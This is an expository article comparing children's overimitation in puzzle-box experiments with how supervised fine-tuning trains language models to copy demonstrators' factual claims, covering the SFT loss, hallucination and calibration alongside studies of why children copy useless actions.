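# Overimitation in Children and the Copying of Demonstrators' Knowledge in Supervised Fine-Tuning

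## Learning from demonstrations: a child at a puzzle box and a model in training

In imitation learning, a learner copies what a demonstrator does or writes. Developmental psychologists study this in children, who learn much of what they can do by watching adults. AI developers use it to turn a raw language model into one that answers questions. Researchers in both fields have found that learners copy more than the lesson requires. Children repeat steps that plainly do nothing, which psychologists call overimitation, and language models learn to reproduce factual claims they have no basis for.

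In one version of the puzzle-box task, an adult puts a sticker in a transparent box and shows a child how to get it out, sliding a bolt and tapping the top along the way, neither of which helps. The adult then puts the sticker back, tells the child to do whatever seems necessary to retrieve it, and leaves the room. The child slides the bolt and taps the top before reaching for the sticker. The New York Times (2005) described a session like this, and most studies still use something like it. *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children’s overimitation* (Marin, Richert and Fong, 2026) describes the usual task as a few irrelevant actions, such as three taps on the top of a box, followed by a necessary one, such as opening a door flap to reach the object inside.

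Suppose a language model's training file contains a request for the life of a minor nineteenth-century botanist, and an answer written by someone who looked her up. The answer gives her birth year as 1847, names her teachers and lists the plants she described. The model's earlier training text mentioned her once or twice, if at all. Training now pushes the model to reproduce the answer word for word, birth year included. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) uses the biography of a little-known person as its stock example of an "unfamiliar" request, one that looks like the others in the training set but calls for something outside the model's knowledge. In this work, a model knows a fact if it can produce the fact when asked.

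The child can see that the tap is useless, whereas the model has no similar way to judge the birth year. The year may be correct, but the model has no basis for claiming it.

### Imitation and emulation

Psychologists distinguish imitation, in which a learner copies the demonstrator's actions, from emulation, in which the learner pursues the same result by any method that works. *Demonstration and Pantomime in the Evolution of Teaching* calls imitation process-oriented and emulation goal-oriented. At the puzzle box, an emulating child notices that the sticker came out through the flap and opens the flap. The child skips the taps, which don't affect the result.

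*Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* describes imitation as copying both the form of an action and its outcome, and emulation as prioritizing the outcome and disregarding the form. Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues add in *'Over-imitation'* that an imitating learner copies intentionally. To test whether a learner needs to see any actions at all, experimenters sometimes use a "ghost" demonstration, in which fishing line moves the parts of the apparatus and nobody touches it. A learner who then works the apparatus has learned from the movement of the objects alone.

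The line between imitation and emulation depends on how closely one compares the actions. Marin and colleagues imagine a demonstrator who holds a stick by the middle with three fingers and taps a box three times. A child grabs another part of the stick with the whole hand and taps once. Many researchers would say the child copied the tapping, even though the grip and the number of taps were different. The child's action could equally be called "process emulation", which means reproducing the procedure by slightly different means. Any claim that children copy faithfully therefore assumes a level of detail for the comparison, usually without stating it. For language models, the training procedure sets a very fine level of detail in advance.

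### How developers make a language model

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and, at each position, adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the actual next token more probable. The chipmaker NVIDIA pretrained its model *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) on 25 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. It holds a great deal of information about the world, though its coverage is very uneven. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, as an exam paper would.

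In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers give the model pairs of prompts and responses and train it to reproduce each response when given its prompt. These responses are the demonstrations. *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports about 5.27 million demonstrations, a little over half of which include written-out reasoning. During SFT, the model learns to respond to a question by answering it, at a certain length and in a certain tone.

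Two further kinds of training usually follow. Preference training uses judgments about which of several responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict these judgments and then scores the learner's own attempts. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the learner on the compared pairs. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a check instead of these judgments. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes such a check for programming tasks, in which software compiles the model's C++ program, runs it against tests, and returns a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 otherwise.

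Developers combine and order these training methods differently. NVIDIA runs RLVR and RLHF together, while OLMo 3, an openly documented model, went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, and was released as it stood after each stage. SFT matters for copying because it measures the model against somebody else's wording. When a test decides the reward, as with the C++ programs, training is much closer to emulation, because any program that passes earns the reward, however little it resembles one a demonstrator would have written.

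Until recently, people usually wrote the demonstrations, but in the large training sets of 2026 many come from other language models. Open Assistant 1, a dataset from 2023, consists of conversations written by volunteers and other contributors, and researchers still experiment on it. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,468 of its demonstrations. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, by contrast, NVIDIA used other developers' models: Kimi K3 for worked solutions in mathematics and science, DeepSeek V4 Pro for mathematical proofs, and GLM-5.2 for competitive programming. It also refreshed its chat examples with responses from Qwen, Kimi and Gemma models. The Turing developers took their mathematics and code demonstrations from Qwen3.5-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For some prompts, they also sampled ten answers from their own model, had a stronger "teacher" model correct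 the wrong ones, and used the corrections as new demonstrations. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a training set built mainly from Nemotron datasets, so demonstrations that one company gathered or generated also shape another company's model.

For open models whose developers publish their training recipes, SFT has largely become a form of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Laboratories that keep their recipes private may rely on human writers either more or less than these developers do.

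This change does not remove the botanist's problem. NVIDIA calls its own model the smaller student, and a larger model likely holds facts that a smaller one does not, just as a writer with an encyclopedia does. The usual quality checks don't remove the problem either. NVIDIA's filters for image questions throw out demonstrations with invented labels or misread charts, and its filters for tool use keep only runs that reached the reference answer. Checks like these test only whether a demonstration is correct, so a demonstration can pass all of them and still contain a fact that a particular learner has no way to recall.

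### What the SFT loss rewards

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) writes out the standard one for SFT, in a setting where another model has produced the responses. With slightly simplified symbols it is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens of the demonstrated response, and $\theta$ stands for the learner's parameters. For each token, the formula uses the probability that the learner gave it, based on the prompt and the demonstrator's earlier tokens. The logarithm of a probability near 1 is near 0, so a token with a high probability adds almost nothing to the sum, while an unlikely token adds a lot. Adding the logarithms of probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, so the sum equals minus the logarithm of the probability of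 the entire response. Minimizing it makes the demonstrator's exact words as probable as possible, which engineers call behavior cloning.

Training pushes hardest on the tokens the model is least able to predict. In a made-up example, the response contains the words "was born in 1847", and the year is treated as a single token. The base model gives "was", "born" and "in" a probability of 0.9 each, so each adds about 0.1 to the loss (using natural logarithms). The model has no basis for predicting the year and can do little better than spread its probability over a century, so 1847 gets 0.01 and adds about 4.6, some 94 percent of the loss on the phrase. The correction is also largest for the year, because training raises the model's internal score for a target token in proportion to one minus the token's current probability, which is 0.1 for "born" and 0.99 for the year.

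The formula has no term for the demonstrator's reasons, and the encyclopedia on the writer's desk is in neither $x$ nor $y$. The formula also has no term for truth, so training would raise the probability of a misprint of 1874 just as strongly if it started from the same probability. Nor is there a term for whether the learner could have produced the year before training began. If the learner leans toward "her date of birth is uncertain", that counts as one more failure to match the demonstration. Likewise, a demonstration that professed ignorance of the capital of France would train the learner to profess ignorance just as strongly.

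Over a large training set, the loss is lowest when the learner's probabilities equal the frequencies with which demonstrators chose each token in each context. Becker and colleagues observe that a factual demonstration signals both how to answer and what to claim. The loss does not distinguish these signals, because it is summed over every token, whether a comma, a date, or a confident "certainly" at the start of a reply.

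Pretraining uses the same kind of loss, and the pressure toward tokens the model failed to predict is how it learns any fact at all, so the formula isn't simply mistaken. But Becker and colleagues think SFT is poorly suited to teaching the model when the botanist was born, because a model needs extensive evidence to absorb a new fact reliably and SFT is a comparatively small stage. The botanist may appear in one example out of millions. The formula also doesn't determine what the model will do later with a different obscure name that no demonstration covered. That has to be tested, and several experiments have linked demonstrations full of unknown facts to more false answers afterwards.

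### Hallucination, calibration and abstention

The usual word for such a false answer is hallucination, which means a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. Researchers often use a narrower definition. Becker and colleagues count claims that contradict real-world facts, which are easier to check. A model that writes "1847" only because biographies of Victorian botanists tend to have dates like that has made an unsupported claim, but a fact-checker would not flag it if the date happened to be right. Whether evidence supports a claim is also separate from whether the model knows it. The birth year in the training file is true even though the learner doesn't know it, and a base model can reproduce a popular misconception every time someone asks.

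Calibration is agreement between how sure a speaker is, or sounds, and how often the speaker is right. A forecaster who says "70 percent chance of rain" is well calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten of those days. A language model's prose can be badly overconfident even when its internal probabilities are well calibrated. The model may give 1847 a probability of 0.01 as someone's birth year, barely more than the years around it, and still write "She was born in 1847", which sounds to a reader like plain knowledge.

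Abstention, which many papers call refusal, means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. It is different from refusing dangerous requests. Abstaining is honest when a model has no basis for an answer, but it makes everything else harder to measure, because a model can avoid hallucinating by never answering. One of the scores that Becker and colleagues report treats every refusal as fully supported by evidence, so a model that always abstained would get a perfect score. They therefore also count how many supported claims a model makes when it does answer.

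A developer who includes the botanist's biography in a training set most likely wants to teach the general lesson that a request for a life story calls for a short, orderly account. The adult at the box wants to show how to reach the sticker. The demonstrations also contain things the demonstrators didn't mean to teach, such as a tap on the lid, a date from an encyclopedia, or a tone justified by the writer's research. Which of these does a faithful copier also learn?

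## Overimitation: what counts as an unnecessary action and how often children copy it

Hoehl and colleagues, who reviewed 54 experiments from 2005 to 2018, define overimitation as the imitation of actions that are perceivably unnecessary for the goal of the demonstrated sequence. By this definition, a child who copies a tap on the lid of the puzzle box overimitates only if the tap does not help to get the sticker and the child could tell that it doesn't.

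The second condition is harder to check. A bolt on the outside of a clear box looks as if it couldn't affect the toy inside, but Hoehl and colleagues point out that a child who has grown up around remote controls might suspect that it does. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, also warn that children misjudge which actions matter even on very simple objects. The best safeguard is to give the box to a second group of children who haven't seen a demonstration. If they open it without touching the bolt, it must be fairly easy to see that the bolt is unnecessary.

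### Copying that falls outside the definition

When a box is opaque, a child can't tell which steps matter, so copying all of them is sensible. Hoehl and colleagues class this copying as learning how an object works.

They also leave out methods that are clumsy but effective. If an adult presses a light switch with a stick when a hand would be easier, a child who does the same has copied a poor method but hasn't added a useless step, because the stick does turn on the light. Researchers don't always make this distinction. For example, *Optimizing imitation* (Speidel, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) counted the use of an unneeded tool as overimitation, even though the tool opened the box. The two habits may well be related, since Hoehl and colleagues cite evidence that children who do more of one tend to do more of the other.

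In a well-known experiment, 14-month-old infants watch an adult lean forward and switch on a touch-sensitive lamp with her head. If her hands are holding something, infants tend not to copy the head movement. If her hands are free, they copy it more often, as though she must have had some reason for not using them. Psychologists call this rational imitation. Using the head is a clumsy method, but it does switch on the lamp, so infants who copy it are not overimitating. Their selectivity is still a reason not to assume that young children copy blindly.

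Hoehl and colleagues also exclude speech from overimitation. They argue that words are so conventional that it is hard to say which part of an utterance was unnecessary to copy. Under their definition, a language model that reproduces a demonstrator's sentences is not overimitating, even if its behavior looks similar to a child's.

Gardiner objected to the term "overimitation" because it suggests that children do more than they saw, when in fact they copy what they saw very precisely. Gardiner preferred "indiscriminate imitation", and Whiten has used "blanket copying". Hoehl and colleagues concede that the label can mislead, but keep it because so many papers already use it. They add that it should not imply a harmful or foolish habit. Usage still varies. Marin and colleagues define overimitation as the near-identical reproduction of a whole sequence, which, taken literally, would include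 copying on an opaque box.

### Chimpanzees and children with the same box

Research on overimitation began with a comparison of species. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, tested 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 three- and four-year-olds from two Scottish nurseries. Their box had two holes. The top hole was behind a bolt, and a barrier inside the box blocked anything pushed through it. The front hole was behind a small door and led to a tube containing a reward (food for the chimpanzees, a sticker for the children).

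The demonstrator always started at the top. She removed the bolt, pushed a metal rod into the hole and hit the barrier. Then she opened the door and used the rod to fetch the reward. She did this with an opaque box and with a clear one, through which an onlooker could see the rod stop at the barrier. Each learner watched three demonstrations before a first attempt and one more before each of two further attempts, and then went through the same routine with the other box. Horner and Whiten counted how often the learner pushed the rod into either hole and calculated what share of these insertions went into the useless one. The medians, in percent, were:

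| Learners | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59 | 6 |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8 | 0 |
| Children, opaque box first | 71 | 80 |
| Children, clear box first | 80 | 75 |

The chimpanzees that started with the opaque box copied the useless insertions, then nearly stopped once they could see inside. Those that started with the clear box mostly ignored the top hole and kept ignoring it with the opaque box, apparently because they remembered what they had seen. For the children, neither the type of box nor the order made a significant difference.

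Horner and Whiten also checked that the chimpanzees understood the physics. Given two rakes, the same animals usually chose the one that could touch the food, and they usually avoided a rake whose path was blocked by a clear barrier. Other research suggests that children of three and four also understand this kind of physics, so the children probably didn't copy the unnecessary actions out of ignorance. The samples were small, though, with six chimpanzees or eight children for each order of boxes. The clear box's reward tube was also painted black, so a child could see the barrier but not the sticker.

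### Children trained to spot useless actions

Two years later Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, named the behavior and tried hard to eliminate it. They first taught 63 children, aged three to five, to recognize unnecessary actions. The experimenter took toy dinosaurs out of eight familiar see-through containers. With a plastic jar, for instance, he tapped the side with a feather and then unscrewed the lid. He asked the child which action he "had to do" and which was silly. He praised right answers and corrected wrong ones by showing that he could get the dinosaur out just as well without the feather. He gave no feedback on the last two containers, to measure what each child had learned. Of the children aged four and over, 76 percent got both right, compared with 41 percent of the younger ones.

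Immediately afterwards, the experimenter brought in an unfamiliar object, also largely transparent, with a toy turtle inside. Each child saw two of three such objects, called the Puzzle Box, the Cage and the Dome. The experimenter retrieved the turtle using both necessary and unnecessary actions. Among the unnecessary ones, on the Puzzle Box he removed a bolt that held nothing shut, and on the Cage he turned a metal basket halfway round. He then put the turtle back, told the child to get it out "however you want", and left the room.

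A baseline group of 62 children of the same age went through the same training but never saw the experimenter open the new objects. Only a small minority of them operated the useless parts. The children who had watched him did so far more often, and Lyons and colleagues express the difference as an odds ratio. If $p_1$ is the share of children who operated the useless part after a demonstration, and $p_0$ is the share who did so without one, the odds ratio is

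$$\text{OR} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

The odds ratio was 147.0 for the Puzzle Box, 21.9 for the Cage and 5.1 for the Dome. All three effects are large, but they differ considerably in size. An odds ratio compares odds rather than probabilities, so a ratio of 147 does not mean that a child was 147 times as likely to pull the bolt. If one child in ten would operate a useless part without a demonstration, an odds ratio of 5.1 means that about 36 percent would do so after one, 21.9 means about 71 percent, and 147 means about 94 percent.

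The training had no visible effect on copying. Children who had spotted every silly action during it copied the unnecessary actions as often as children who had struggled to spot them.

Lyons and colleagues then tested whether the children were only playing along with an experiment. The experimenter told each child that the study was over and handed out a prize, while an assistant carried the objects back in for the next participant. The experimenter then pretended to remember that the assistant sometimes forgot to put the turtles back, said he was in a hurry, and asked the child to check. Because nobody seemed to be watching and a busy adult was waiting, the children had good reason to skip the unnecessary actions.

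The researchers found no significant drop in copying on the Cage or the Dome. Copying did drop on the Puzzle Box, but the children still pulled the bolt about four times as often as the baseline group, with an odds ratio of 6.9. Substituting $p_1 = 4p_0$ and this odds ratio into the formula gives a baseline rate of about 12 percent, so about half of the children pulled the bolt in the covert check. With the same baseline, the earlier odds ratio of 147 implies that around 95 percent did so in the main test. So on the object with the strongest effect, close to half of the copying disappeared once the children thought the study had finished. Lyons and colleagues reasonably emphasize how much copying remained, but the loss also matters. The decline on the Dome was also fairly close to significant, and with about 30 children per object, a moderate drop could easily go undetected.

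Next, 29 new children had the same training and then an explicit warning. The experimenter reminded them of the feather and said that he might do something "silly and extra" with the new object too. He told them to watch for it and leave it out, and repeated the instruction just before leaving the room. These children copied about as often as those in the first experiment, who had received no warning. The samples were again small, with roughly 15 children for each of the two objects, because each child was tested on only one. The result rules out the possibility that the warning worked on nearly everyone, but it may have had a weaker benefit.

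When the experimenter performed the useless action on a separate object, unconnected to the one that held the turtle, the children mostly left it out, and copying did fall to the baseline level. This exception has become important in the debate over why children overimitate.

### Age, species and culture

No single percentage describes how often children overimitate, because studies measure it differently. Horner and Whiten measured a share of tool insertions, whereas Lyons and colleagues recorded whether a child operated a part at all. Other researchers count repetitions, or score a child as an overimitator for a single useless action. Marin and colleagues note that many scoring schemes ignore the order of the actions, and that results also depend on who demonstrates. Recent experiments have replaced the usual unfamiliar adult with parents, teachers, puppets and robots, with mixed results.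 Comparisons are safest within one experiment, or between experiments that use nearly the same box.

On the transparent version of Horner and Whiten's box, which researchers have used with more age groups than any other, people copy more of the useless actions as they get older. According to Hoehl and colleagues, children of 23 months copy almost none of them. The rate rises by about 45 percent between late infancy and the preschool years, rises slowly from three to six, and approaches its maximum in adults. McGuigan, Gladstone and Cook (2012), in *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, found it surprising that so few researchers had pursued the adult result, since adults have less obvious reasons to copy everything they see.

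Marsh and colleagues also found that older children copied more useless actions, in a study of 94 children aged five to eight. The demonstrator used simple objects and added a useless action to each task, such as tapping the lid of a box twice before lifting it off to reach a toy duck. Although the researchers asked the children to get the duck out as quickly as they could, 62 percent copied at least one useless action over five trials. Children who watched a live demonstrator copied an average of 2.9 of the five useless actions, compared with 1.2 for those who watched a video. When the children later rated the actions from sensible to silly, those who had copied a useless action tended to rate it as sillier than those who had left it out did.

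Part of the increase with age may reflect better memory. A demonstration with useless steps is usually longer than one without, so a two-year-old may skip the extra steps because there are too many to remember. To account for this, Speidel and colleagues designed a box on which a four-step sequence could be mostly necessary or mostly useless. Three of the four steps helped when the box was locked, but only the last one helped when it was unlocked. Children between two and a half and five copied more of both sequences as they got older, which suggests that overimitation rises partly because children get better at reproducing any sequence. The same paper describes an earlier experiment in which children who had to wait before their turn were more likely to forget the useless action than the useful one.

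The age trend has exceptions. In one study that Hoehl and colleagues review, five-year-olds copied fewer useless actions than three-year-olds did when the actions occurred during a familiar activity such as making a sandwich. The older children may have been better at keeping track of what each step was for, which is much harder to tell with an unfamiliar box.

Great apes have not so far been found to overimitate. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (2021) reports that chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans skip the actions they identify as irrelevant and go straight for the goal. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a 2023 review that is skeptical of several claims about human uniqueness, describes the claim about overimitation as the most convincing of them. Overimitation is not uniquely human, however, because pet dogs do something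 similar. Mackie and Huber (2024) tested 81 dogs in *Dogs with prior experience of a task still overimitate their caregiver*. The dogs could get a toy ball by opening a bucket, but some copied their caregiver's unnecessary step onto a box even after they had learned from experience how the task worked.

Overimitation is widespread among humans, but its frequency varies between societies. Hoehl and colleagues list positive results from preschool children in several Western countries, Japan and Vanuatu, and from Aboriginal Australian and South African Bushman communities. The clearest exception is the Aka, hunter-gatherers in the Central African Republic. Aka children aged four to seven showed almost no overimitation, about as little as Western two-year-olds, although Aka adults copied as much as Western adults. Ngandu children, whom the same researchers tested, copied far more than Aka children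 of the same age. Children in Vanuatu copied more than American children when the adult presented the task as a practical one, but both groups copied a great deal when the adult presented it as a custom. Parents in Vanuatu were also more inclined than American parents to regard conforming as a sign of intelligence. Upbringing is therefore a plausible cause of the variation, but researchers have compared too few societies to be sure.

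*The cost–benefit trade-off in young children's overimitation behaviour* (Nielsen, Grant and Tomaselli, 2022) compared 48 Australian and 39 Bushman children aged three to six. In each of two trials, an adult tapped a cube three times on the lid of a box before opening it, making six taps in all. Among the children who saw this, the Australians tapped 5.8 times on average and the Bushman children 5.1 times. Children who saw no demonstration hardly tapped at all. Individual children varied widely, and the researchers excluded one who only tapped, 57 times on the first trial and 62 on the second. They found no effect of age but suspect that their age groups were too small to show one.

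The experiment also tested whether copying left children with fewer toys. The adult's method opened the side of the box with one toy and locked the side with two, but children who had watched the adult ended up with about as many toys as children who had worked things out for themselves. So an action can be unnecessary without leaving the child much worse off. Nielsen and colleagues note a less favorable interpretation, however, because the children had seen how the lock worked and could have used it to reach the side with two toys, but generally didn't.

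### Do laboratory games inflate the rates?

In these studies, a friendly adult very deliberately does something pointless and then hands the child the box. Hoehl and colleagues suggest that the child may conclude that the adult is testing whether they were paying attention, or that the toy has rules. Copying the pointless action wastes a few seconds but has no bad consequences for the child. Preschoolers are also quick to read an adult's wishes into a test, and will change a correct answer if an experimenter asks the same question twice.

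In Horner and Whiten's pilot study, children told the experimenter that the game was about copying, and were eager to show how well they could do it. In the main experiment, she therefore left the room during each attempt and told the children she would not be able to see, while a camera hidden behind some toys recorded them. The children still copied, and they typically put the bolt and door back before calling her in. But a child who already believes that the game is about copying may keep playing it alone, so the experimenter's absence does not fully rule out that the children copied for this reason.

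The strongest reply comes from people who did not know they were in an experiment. *Social Learning in the Real-World* (Whiten, Allan and colleagues, 2016) tested visitors to Edinburgh Zoo with a transparent puzzle box placed among the interactive games. As a visitor approached, a researcher posing as another visitor opened the box with the usual mixture of useful and useless actions, laughed at the message inside, put it back and walked off. She did not speak to the visitor or offer any instruction. Of the 100 visitors who saw this, 84 copied some or all of the useless actions. Of the 121 who saw no demonstration, 18 did any of them. The odds ratio is about 30, between the figures for the Puzzle Box and the Cage. The visitors were aged 4 to 62, and the rate of copying did not differ significantly between younger children, older children and adults.

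The study did not assign people to the two groups at random, because visitors who reached the box before the researcher could begin went into the comparison group. The researchers also recorded only people who got the message out. Neither problem is likely to explain the gap between 84 percent and 15 percent. A more serious limitation is that a row of games at a zoo is still a playful setting, where people lose nothing by using an inefficient method.

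The usual experiment may also push the rates up because most children see only demonstrations that include the useless action, whereas in daily life people do things in different ways. Evans and colleagues (2018) varied how many demonstrators performed a useless action in front of children aged four to six. The children tended to adopt the majority's method, except when it included the useless action.

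McGuigan and Robertson (2015), in *The influence of peers on the tendency of 3- and 4-year-old children*, found a different effect of majorities and provided the most direct evidence that an audience matters. Their demonstrators were other children. Participants used the efficient method at first, but began copying the useless actions after watching additional children perform them. The experimenters then declared the study over and gave each child one more turn in private. McGuigan and Robertson report that the useless actions disappeared on this turn, and conclude that the children had been conforming to the group.

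This seems to contradict the covert test by Lyons and colleagues, in which many children kept copying after the study was supposedly over. The results may differ because the children in Lyons's study learned from an adult and had never opened the object any other way, whereas those in McGuigan and Robertson's had already used the efficient method themselves. Such experience often reduces copying, but not always. Hoehl and colleagues describe five-year-olds who first saw an efficient demonstration and afterwards performed useless actions no more often than children who had seen no demonstration. The preschoolers in Speidel and colleagues' study also saw and used an efficient method first, but they copied the useless steps as soon as they saw them in a video.

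## Why children copy actions they can see are useless

Psychologists have four main explanations for overimitation. Watching children copy does not show which is right, because an unnecessary tap on a container's lid looks the same whatever the reason for it. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013), in *Why do children overimitate?*, point out that a child might tap because tapping seems necessary to get the toy inside, because the adult tapped, or because tapping is part of the activity. The explanations predict different things about when a child will stop tapping and how the child will treat someone else who leaves the tap out.

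Lyons and colleagues proposed automatic causal encoding, the first explanation in the table below. Kenward and Keupp and colleagues developed the normative explanation. Over and Carpenter (2013) defend the affiliative explanation in *The Social Side of Imitation*, and Csibra and Gergely proposed natural pedagogy.

| Explanation | Why the child taps the lid | What should stop the tapping |
|---|---|---|
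| Automatic causal encoding | The child has come to believe that tapping helps | Clear evidence that tapping could not affect the toy |
| Normative | The child thinks this is how the thing ought to be done | A sign that only the result matters, or a more important rule |
| Affiliative | The child wants to be like the adult, or to please the adult | The adult's absence, or a dislike of the adult |
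| Natural pedagogy | The child expects adults who teach to show something worth knowing | An adult who is not addressing anyone |

### Do children believe that the action works?

Children grow up among objects whose workings they can't see or wouldn't understand. Lyons and colleagues think children cope by treating whatever an adult deliberately does to a new object as evidence of how it works. On this view, a child who watches an adult pull a bolt that visibly holds nothing shut comes to believe that the bolt matters. Instructions to do only what is necessary shouldn't reduce copying, because the child now counts the bolt as necessary. The warning about "silly and extra" actions tested this prediction, and it made no detectable difference to copying.

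The way children copied also seemed to support the idea. On the Cage, some children saw the adult turn the basket by a handle close to its axis, which made it needlessly hard to turn. Of those who then turned the basket themselves, 78 percent found an easier grip. Lyons and colleagues argue that children who cared about efficiency must have thought the turn itself was necessary. But a child who thought turning the basket was a rule of the game could also have picked the better handle.

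The researchers' most important test used an object called the Igloo, which had two halves and a removable connector. The experimenter did something useless to one half and then got a toy turtle out of the other. Some of the 29 children saw the halves joined by the connector, and the rest saw them with a gap between. Even three-month-old babies show surprise when one object seems to affect another without touching it, so the researchers expected that no child would think acting on one half could affect the other across the gap. A child who was copying to be sociable would have no reason to copy less when there was a gap.

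The children copied much more when the connector was in place, with an odds ratio of 5.3. Without it, they did not perform the useless action significantly more often than children who had seen no demonstration. Each version had only about 15 children, and the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). Even so, Hoehl and colleagues, who favor a mixture of explanations, concede that social motives alone can't easily explain the result.

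In other experiments, children do copy across a gap. Keupp and colleagues used three games in which the adult performed the useless action on a part that didn't touch the main apparatus, and children often copied it. Hoehl and colleagues cite several similar studies and suggest that social pressure explains the difference. The children with the Igloo were alone and had just been rewarded in training for spotting silly actions. In the other studies, the experimenter stayed in the room and sometimes described the actions as a custom. A gap therefore seems to stop children mainly when nobody is watching. When they do copy across one, they probably have a reason other than a false belief about how the object works.

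Before five-year-olds took their turn, Kenward and two colleagues asked them whether they would perform the useless action, and why. The children could explain what the necessary action was for. But many of those who planned to perform the useless one said they didn't know why they would, and according to Marsh and colleagues only 10 percent gave a causal reason. Many were also unsure whether the action was needed. These answers don't show the firm false belief that Lyons's account requires, though children may hold beliefs they can't put into words.

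Marsh and colleagues' silliness ratings are stronger evidence that confusion doesn't cause the copying. Depending on the object, children rated the useless action 1.4 to 2.2 points sillier than a useful one on a five-point scale, yet most of them had copied at least one useless action. Older children saw a bigger difference between the two kinds of action and also copied more. If confusion were the cause, copying should decline as understanding improves. The evidence that children rated copied actions as sillier is statistically weaker (p = 0.05), but the argument doesn't depend on it.

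But these objects were familiar, and Lyons's claim is about unfamiliar ones. The ratings show that children can overimitate without misunderstanding anything, but an unfamiliar device might still confuse them. Other researchers have therefore performed the useless actions after the goal was achieved, or with no goal. Hoehl and colleagues report that children copied these actions at high rates too.

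Some results fit more than one explanation. In a 2011 experiment from Lyons's laboratory, children raced an orangutan puppet to a reward and repeatedly lost because they stuck to the adult's slow method. Perhaps even losing didn't change their belief that the useless steps were necessary. Hoehl and colleagues suggest instead that the children thought the puppet should follow the same rules, and were playing fair.

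Confusion probably still plays some part. Frick and colleagues found that children overimitated less when the adult used one tool for the useless action, circling a bottle with a string, and another for the useful one, making a hook from a pipe cleaner. When the same tool does both jobs, its success at the second may make the first look useful too. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* reports that this effect increases copying. It also reports more copying after a child has failed, perhaps because the failure gives the child good reason to trust the adult's method.

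### How the thing ought to be done

Keupp and colleagues describe several ways a child could interpret what an adult is doing when the adult taps a box with a stick, then opens its door to make a toy available. A confused child thinks that both the tapping and opening the door help make the toy available. A child who copies for the adult's sake sees the two as separate acts and performs both. On the normative account, the child may know that the tapping does nothing to make the toy available, but sees it as an essential part of a larger activity. Similarly, a soccer player could get the ball over the line more easily by carrying it, but would then no longer be playing soccer.

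If the child decides instead that the point is to get the toy, they can skip the tapping and open the door in any way that works. The same child can therefore rationally overimitate on one occasion and emulate on another.

Children are more likely to copy an action when the adult seems to be drawing attention to it. In an experiment by Southgate and colleagues, an adult moved a toy animal to a house in a particular style. Children who already knew that the house was the animal's home tended to copy the style, presumably because it was the only new thing in the demonstration. Children who didn't know this were more likely to just put the animal in the house.

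Keupp and colleagues used this effect in a study of 48 three-year-olds and 47 five-year-olds. With some children, the adult first showed what the game could do, such as ring a bell. She then performed the whole sequence, including the useless action, and called it by a made-up name such as "daxing". With the others, she skipped the preview and called the sequence something like "ringing the bells". After each child had taken a turn, a puppet played the game twice, once with the useless action and once without it.

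The puppet helps to separate the explanations because it rings the bell without the useless action. A child who had thought the action was necessary should learn from this that it isn't, and have no reason to object. A child who only wants to be like the adult has no obvious reason to correct a puppet. But a child who thinks the action is part of daxing does have a reason, because the puppet has daxed incorrectly even though it rang the bell.

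The children often copied the useless action under both descriptions. They protested only when the puppet left it out, and they protested more when the adult had emphasized the method. In that condition, they also said the omission was a mistake when the adult asked. Kenward had already reported similar protests in 2012. The warm-up in Keupp's study encouraged children to correct the puppet, which probably increased the protests overall, but it can't explain why they objected only to turns that left the action out. The adult always used the made-up name and the preview together, so the study can't show which of them made the difference.

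Protest is the best evidence for the normative explanation, but the way an adult presents a task can also change how much children copy. Hoehl and colleagues cite several studies in which children overimitated more when the adult presented the actions as a custom than when she presented them as a means to an end. The adult doesn't have to say that the actions are a custom. Watson-Jones and colleagues demonstrated actions that left every object as it had been at the start, so there was no practical result to aim for. Preschoolers copied these more faithfully than actions that changed something.

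Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2015) found that children overimitated less when they acted in a different context from the original demonstration. The children had apparently remembered both the useful part and the full routine, and chose the one that suited the context.

In a 2016 experiment by Keupp and others, the experimenter lost a valuable item when the useless action was performed. Children then copied the action less often, whether the adult had presented the task as a custom or as a practical job. They also criticized a puppet less for leaving it out. A child who thought the action was necessary might still have skipped it to avoid the loss, so the drop in copying alone doesn't rule out confusion. But the milder criticism of the puppet suggests that children were weighing a rule about doing the task properly against a rule about not harming people.

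### Copying for the adult's sake

Over and Carpenter attribute the mix of faithful and selective copying to what children want from a situation. Children who want to learn a skill tend to copy just the parts that work, while those who want to belong, or to show someone "I am like you", copy the useless parts too. Pressure from other people can make children copy more faithfully, and they may feel it even when nobody says anything.

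If this is right, a threat to belonging should make children copy more, and it does. Children copied an adult more faithfully after watching videos of a group of shapes excluding another shape. Five-year-olds also try to let the demonstrator see them imitating, as if to communicate something by it. In a study of conformity, four-year-olds went along with a majority's wrong answer on about 40 percent of trials when they answered in public, but almost never in private.

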